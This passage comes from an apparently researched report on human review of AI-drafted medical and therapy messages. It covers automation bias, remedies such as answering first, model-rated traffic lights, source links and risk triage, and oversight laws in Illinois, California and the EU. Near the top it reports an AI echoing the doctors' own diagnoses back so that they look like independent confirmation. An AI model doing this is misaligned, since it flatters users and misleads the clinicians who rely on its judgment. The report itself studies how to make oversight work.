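The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. Doctors who get their own opinions back may take them as independent confirmation. Software could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

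Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. That is a modest amount of time for a difficult diagnosis, but three times what AI drafts seem to save on a patient's message. For messages, asking the doctor one question before the draft appears might be enough, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today. If the doctor clicks "yes" and the draft doesn't mention urgent care, the software can point out the mismatch. That would take a few seconds and might have helped some of the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis to catch it.

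### Marking doubtful advice

An AI's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, as the trial of AMIE in Boston showed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings from other AIs instead. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw a rating of the advice on each case, averaged from three models of different families and shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. These doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test as well.

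They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned this remedy at random and tested it on errors. Running three more models on a draft also costs very little compared with a doctor's time.

The result may not carry over fully to real errors. The researchers created the errors by altering sound advice, and three other models would probably detect such changes easily. When an AI makes a mistake by itself, other models may well make the same one because they were trained on much of the same text, and the light would then be green. A doctor used to the lights may check a green draft less than a draft with no light, and the trial's overall score can't show whether that happened. The score also can't separate the effect of the lights from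 the effect of the information about ChatGPT's accuracy.

A light also applies to the whole answer. In a long message, marking the one doubtful sentence would be more useful because it would show the doctor where to look.

### Linking claims to sources

Therapists who tried TheraTrack's linked summaries sometimes trusted them without clicking the links. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how sources affect doctors' decisions. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then with an answer from an AI called CORA and the sources it cited. They also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer.

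Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors' reactions when they and CORA disagreed are more revealing:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who saw a convincing source usually accepted CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They had read the sources and had already committed to an answer, but neither precaution was enough to protect them from CORA's errors.

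Doctors had good reason to believe CORA. It was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column. Even in the second column it was right in 50 of 75, and doctors who stuck to their own answers there were wrong more often than right. A source that seems to support an answer is evidence for it, but not conclusive evidence, and doctors can't tell at the time whether a disagreement is one of those CORA got right.

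Doctors decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and someone who already liked CORA's answer may have judged its sources more kindly. The study also did not randomize sources, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been to harder questions. With only 23 such cases, the 35% is a rough figure.

Checking sources also takes time, and doctors judged that about two in five of CORA's sources didn't support its answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than working it out alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. So a link should lead to the exact line that supports a claim, preferably in the patient's own message or record. Links still can't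 show what a draft leaves out, such as the child's need for hospital treatment.

### Reading only the risky drafts

The other remedies add to the professional's work on each draft. Sending professionals only the risky drafts reduces how much they read overall, and could also help them review more effectively, because errors are more common in those drafts.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. Software flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 sound ones, so the doctor has 114 to read. About 14% of them contain an error, instead of 2%. The results depend on how well he reads them:

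| Arrangement | Drafts read | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor reads everything and catches a third | 1,000 | 7 | 13 |
| Doctor reads flagged drafts and catches a third | 114 | 5 | 15 |
| Doctor reads flagged drafts and catches 80% | 114 | 13 | 7 |
| The same, but the software flags only 10 of the 20 errors | 108 | 8 | 12 |

If the doctor was catching only a third of the errors, he loses very little by skipping 886 drafts, and patients are safer than before if he spends some of the time he saves on reading the rest properly. If he was already checking well, the arrangement does harm. All of these figures are invented, and the 80% is a hope based on experiments with pictures.

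How well this works also depends on what the software reads. A program that read only the draft would miss the problem with the reply about stomach viruses, because the danger was in what the family had written. The program has to read the patient's message too. Guo and colleagues describe several models that sort patients' messages by risk and urgency. When one health service used a program to route messages to the right staff, replies came faster and fewer staff had to handle each message. Routing messages is a different task from finding bad drafts, but this result shows that automatic sorting can work in a real inbox.

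To develop automatic checks for errors, Stanford researchers collected 146,681 real messages, each with the AI's draft and the reply the clinician finally sent (*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, 2025). But a program trained only on the clinicians' corrections would learn to find the errors clinicians already catch, and would treat drafts containing errors they missed as good.

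A clinic could test its software the way it tests its doctors, by planting errors in the drafts before the software sorts them, and then compare the two miss rates. Even software that misses a fifth of errors does better than doctors who miss two thirds.

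## Laws that require a professional to review what AI says

Illinois, California and the European Union have each passed a law that encourages or requires a human to check an AI assistant's work. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy and requires a professional to approve any treatment recommendation it produces. California lets a clinic leave a warning off an AI-written message if a licensed person has read it. The EU will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. None of the three laws requires a clinic to measure how many errors its reviewers miss.

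| | Illinois, AI in therapy | California, AB 3030 | EU, Article 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No, it starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What counts as review? | "Review and approval", with no definition | "Read and reviewed", with no definition | Oversight suited to the risk, not approval of each message |
| Who answers for an approved message that does harm? | The professional, who has "full responsibility" | Ordinary liability law decides | National and product liability law decide |
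| Must anyone show that reviewers catch errors? | No | No | Not directly, but the maker must design for effective oversight |

### What a therapist in Illinois can use between sessions

The governor of Illinois signed the therapy law on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* lets therapists use AI for administrative work, such as reminders and billing, and for "supplementary support", such as keeping therapy notes. It bans AI from "therapeutic communication" with clients, which includes giving guidance, offering reassurance and talking with them to understand their thoughts. It also bans AI from detecting emotions or mental states and from making therapeutic decisions by itself.

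The Act doesn't mention homework apps, but its definitions suggest how it would treat the tools a client might use between sessions:

| Tool | Allowed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder to bring a worksheet on Friday | Yes | It is administrative |
| Exercise that AI drafts and the therapist approves | Probably | AI may produce recommendations if the therapist reviews and approves them |
| Summary of the client's diary for the therapist | Partly | AI may prepare records, but may not infer the client's mood |
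| Chatbot that guides the client through an exercise | Almost certainly not | It gives guidance directly to the client |
| Software that flags suicidal messages | Unclear | The ban on detecting mental states has no exception for emergencies |
| Self-help chatbot the client finds alone | Possibly | The Act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy |

Limbic Care, as NHS therapists used it, falls in the fourth row. A therapist who assigned the app would be taking a risk, although a company could argue that a client's home isn't a "clinical or professional setting", which the definition of therapeutic communication requires. Closer supervision wouldn't help, because the ban has no exception for a chatbot whose messages staff read afterwards, as Therabot's staff did, or for one that a therapist watches live.

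Even the second row is less certain than it looks. One section of the Act lets AI generate recommendations that a therapist approves, while another limits AI to support that does "not involve therapeutic communication". An encouraging message about the client's phone call is arguably both a recommendation and therapeutic communication. The Act also omits physicians from its list of licensed professionals, so its limits on how a professional may use AI don't clearly apply to psychiatrists.

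Its consent rule requires the client to agree in writing to the specific use of AI before it helps with a recorded or transcribed session. Accepting general terms of service doesn't count. The rule doesn't seem to cover a diary that the client writes between sessions, although the diary may be just as private.

Oddly, a client who dreads phone calls may therefore be free to practise with a chatbot that his therapist knows nothing about, but not with one that she chose and monitors. Legislators could fix this by allowing a supervised tool under stated conditions, such as a limited set of exercises and a person on duty to respond to alerts.

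### California's notice and who can skip it

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. This notice goes at the top of an email, stays on the screen throughout a chat, and is spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills don't need it.

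The notice is also unnecessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. The reviewer can be a nurse and doesn't have to know the patient. The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record or the clinic to keep evidence of the review. It also doesn't specify when the review must happen, though Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) interprets it as requiring review before the message is sent. That makes sense, because a patient needs the notice when she reads the message.

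So the dizzy patient would see a notice throughout her Tuesday chat with the clinic's chatbot. If the chatbot instead drafted a reply and a doctor approved it on Wednesday, she would see no notice.

The exemption rewards nominal review to some extent, because a doctor who skims a draft gets the same exemption as one who checks it against the record. A doctor who approves a draft without reading it doesn't qualify, but a regulator would have trouble proving that the doctor hadn't read it. Complaints are unlikely to provide evidence, because a patient who got no notice may not know that AI was involved. Reviewers miss many errors, and when a hurried reviewer misses one, the exemption lets the message reach the patient without a warning.

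Avoiding the notice is a small reward for review, however, because adding a line to the top of an email takes almost no effort, while a review takes a professional's time. A clinic that doesn't mind the notice has no reason under AB 3030 to review anything, and one that does mind may worry that patients will trust the message less. A better rule would require a notice whether or not a professional reviewed the message, and make it more informative, for example "AI drafted this message and Dr Lee checked it on Wednesday". Clinics could also log how long each draft stays open. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes 36 seconds to read, so a clinic would struggle to defend a log full of three-second approvals.

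Other California rules limit what a clinic can do with a notice alone. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979, a newer bill, explains that in California only a licensed human may practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients. A doctor doesn't have to meet the patient or talk to them in real time if the standard of care permits remote treatment. An arrangement like g-AMIE's, in which a doctor signs off on a diagnosis hours after the interview, could therefore be lawful.

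Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. It requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to let professionals use their own judgment when AI informs care, and bans AI from independently doing clinical work that requires a licence. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so it is probably not in force yet. The bill's July version also barred clinics from using AI to guide unlicensed staff in work that requires a licence. If the final law kept that ban, it could affect Akido, whose medical assistants follow prompts from its software. Akido would presumably argue that asking a patient questions doesn't require a licence.

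### When an approved message does harm

Suppose the chatbot's draft tells the dizzy patient to drink more water, the doctor approves it without noticing her new medication, and she falls and breaks a hip. In California, using AI doesn't lower the standard of care the doctor must meet, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors ordinarily use in similar circumstances.

It is less clear what the standard of care requires of a doctor who checks AI drafts. If most doctors would have missed the same error, the doctor could argue that he was as careful as his colleagues. The patient's lawyer could answer that a careful doctor reads the patient's message and her list of medicines before approving any draft. The court's decision may depend on whether it compares him with doctors who review AI drafts or with doctors who write their own replies.

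The clinic and the software company may also be liable. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, existing law stops them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the doctor's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between their own mistake and the injury.

In a hypothetical case with $500,000 in damages, if a jury finds the company 40% at fault, its share is $200,000. If the doctor's approval instead counts as a superseding cause, the company owes nothing, even though it wrote the software that produced the bad advice.

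AB 2575 would have ruled out that defence. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), defendants could still have presented evidence that the doctor shared the blame, so the company in the example would have paid only its 40% share. The bill would also have protected workers from being punished solely for overriding or relying on an AI's output.

Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, recounts his objection that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to settle disputes about clinical standards. His veto message didn't discuss the rule on superseding causes. That rule could return in a separate bill, since it would be applied by courts, which already hear malpractice cases.

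Illinois assigns responsibility more simply, requiring a therapist who uses AI to keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the state rather than the client. The Act doesn't explicitly release the software company from its own responsibility, so an injured client might still be able to sue both the therapist and the company.

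### Europe's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three rules that names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The maker must design the system so that overseers can do these things, and the organization using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

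Article 14 does not require a professional to approve each message an assistant sends. Alan's arrangement for Mo, in which a doctor checks messages within 15 minutes and can stop the chatbot, might satisfy it. But the oversight has to suit the system's risks, so a maker would need a good reason to let patients read advice about medicines before anyone has checked it.

The Act's reach depends on what an assistant is for:

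- Health: Software intended to help diagnose or treat a patient usually counts as a medical device, and it is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This would probably cover a system like g-AMIE and the Dutch version of Dora. A chatbot that offers only general wellness tips may fall outside.
- Tutoring: Software that evaluates what pupils have learned, including to steer their learning, can be high-risk. A chat about one sign error may not be, but a tool that grades a pupil and decides what she studies next probably is.
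- Advice: A tool that a public authority uses to judge who qualifies for benefits can be high-risk. A charity's tool for drafting answers, such as Caddy, probably wouldn't be.

Britain is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't cover Dora's calls to patients in Oxford or Eedi's lessons in English schools. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These may settle some borderline cases.

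None of these duties apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before they were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that medical device makers asked for their own route to compliance but didn't get it. They may get it later, because the Commission has also proposed making the medical device rules the main framework for AI in devices, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains. Article 14 may therefore never apply to medical assistants in its present form.

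A grace period could delay the law's effects further. If a company lawfully sells a model of its system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Most makers of assistants update them often and would soon lose this exemption. But the rule gives a company some reason to keep selling an old version when a safer one is ready.

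Article 14 comes closest to requiring proof that oversight works, because a maker must show that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. But a maker might try to satisfy the part about automation bias with a warning in the manual and a training video. Results from testing whether the intended reviewers catch planted errors would be much more convincing.

For now, organizations have a weaker duty to support their staff's "AI literacy", and the amended Act states that this doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

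### Advice from psychotherapists

Professional bodies can ask for more than the law does. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) gives advice from a working group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association (APA). The advice is neither APA policy nor a formal practice guideline, so therapists are not required to follow it.

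The working group holds that professionals remain responsible for their decisions, regardless of what informed them. It recommends that psychologists form their own view before consulting an AI when feasible, verify its output, and review AI-assisted notes before they enter a record. They should treat AI-generated text as "an object of critical analysis" rather than a draft that needs light editing. For example, a therapist reading an AI summary of nine diary entries would first ask herself what she expected to find, then look for what is missing.

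Cooper and colleagues recognize how hard that last step is, since a psychologist who can't name what is missing won't notice an omission. They also argue that being aware of the problem isn't enough, citing the trial in which doctors with AI training still followed faulty advice. Their view of reviewers is more realistic than that of either American law. But the first safeguard they propose, thinking independently, depends on a busy therapist remembering to do it, unless the software asks for her view first.

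They also advise evaluating a tool before it becomes part of daily work, because declining a tool is easier than removing it. This advice is most useful to whoever buys the software, who is often not the therapist.

### Access and blame

The best argument for mandatory review is that a qualified person checks the software's messages before patients see them, and risks their licence in doing so. Even a reviewer who misses most errors stops some bad messages from reaching patients. A review requirement also prevents a company from selling cheap medical advice and leaving patients to check it. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that Illinois's regulator defended the therapy law by saying that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals".

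Requiring professional review can reduce access to care. California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill similar to the Illinois law, with only one vote against it in the final Assembly vote and none in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it too, partly because professionals would have had to approve routine screening results directly. If approving a questionnaire result takes two minutes, a clinic that screens 1,000 people needs about 33 hours of a professional's time, much of it spent on people with low scores. Requiring approval only for results above a certain score and a random sample of the rest would take far less time.

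How much patients lose also depends on the tool and on what they would otherwise have. Limbic's app did no better than a workbook when people used it alone, so losing the app would matter little to someone with the workbook. Therabot did better than a waiting list, and a person on a waiting list in Illinois might reasonably prefer a supervised chatbot to nothing.

The other objection is that the law can turn the professional into a scapegoat. Supporters of AB 2575 argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems and that the workers take the blame when the systems fail. A doctor who has to approve 50 drafts a day of 150 words each needs 30 minutes to read them, before he opens any patient's record. If the clinic allows him ten minutes, he takes responsibility for messages he can't have read, and the clinic can point to his approval when one does harm.

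AB 2575 might not have been a good remedy for this. Its opponents, including the California Medical Association, hospitals and technology companies, argued that it would overload clinicians with disclosures and reduce access to useful tools. Its April version required clinics to give staff 90 days' notice before using a new system, which is a long wait if the new system fixes a dangerous fault in the old one. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that hospitals could not have acted against a worker who overrode the AI "even when a patient is harmed". But the April version protected workers only from action based solely on their overriding or following the AI, and they still had to meet the standard of care.

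A narrower rule could make employers responsible for the conditions of review. Regulators might interpret the duty in AB 1979 to take "reasonable steps" this way if they decide that ten minutes for 50 drafts isn't reasonable. They could start by asking clinics how long reviewers spend on each draft and what share of planted errors they catch, both of which software can easily record.
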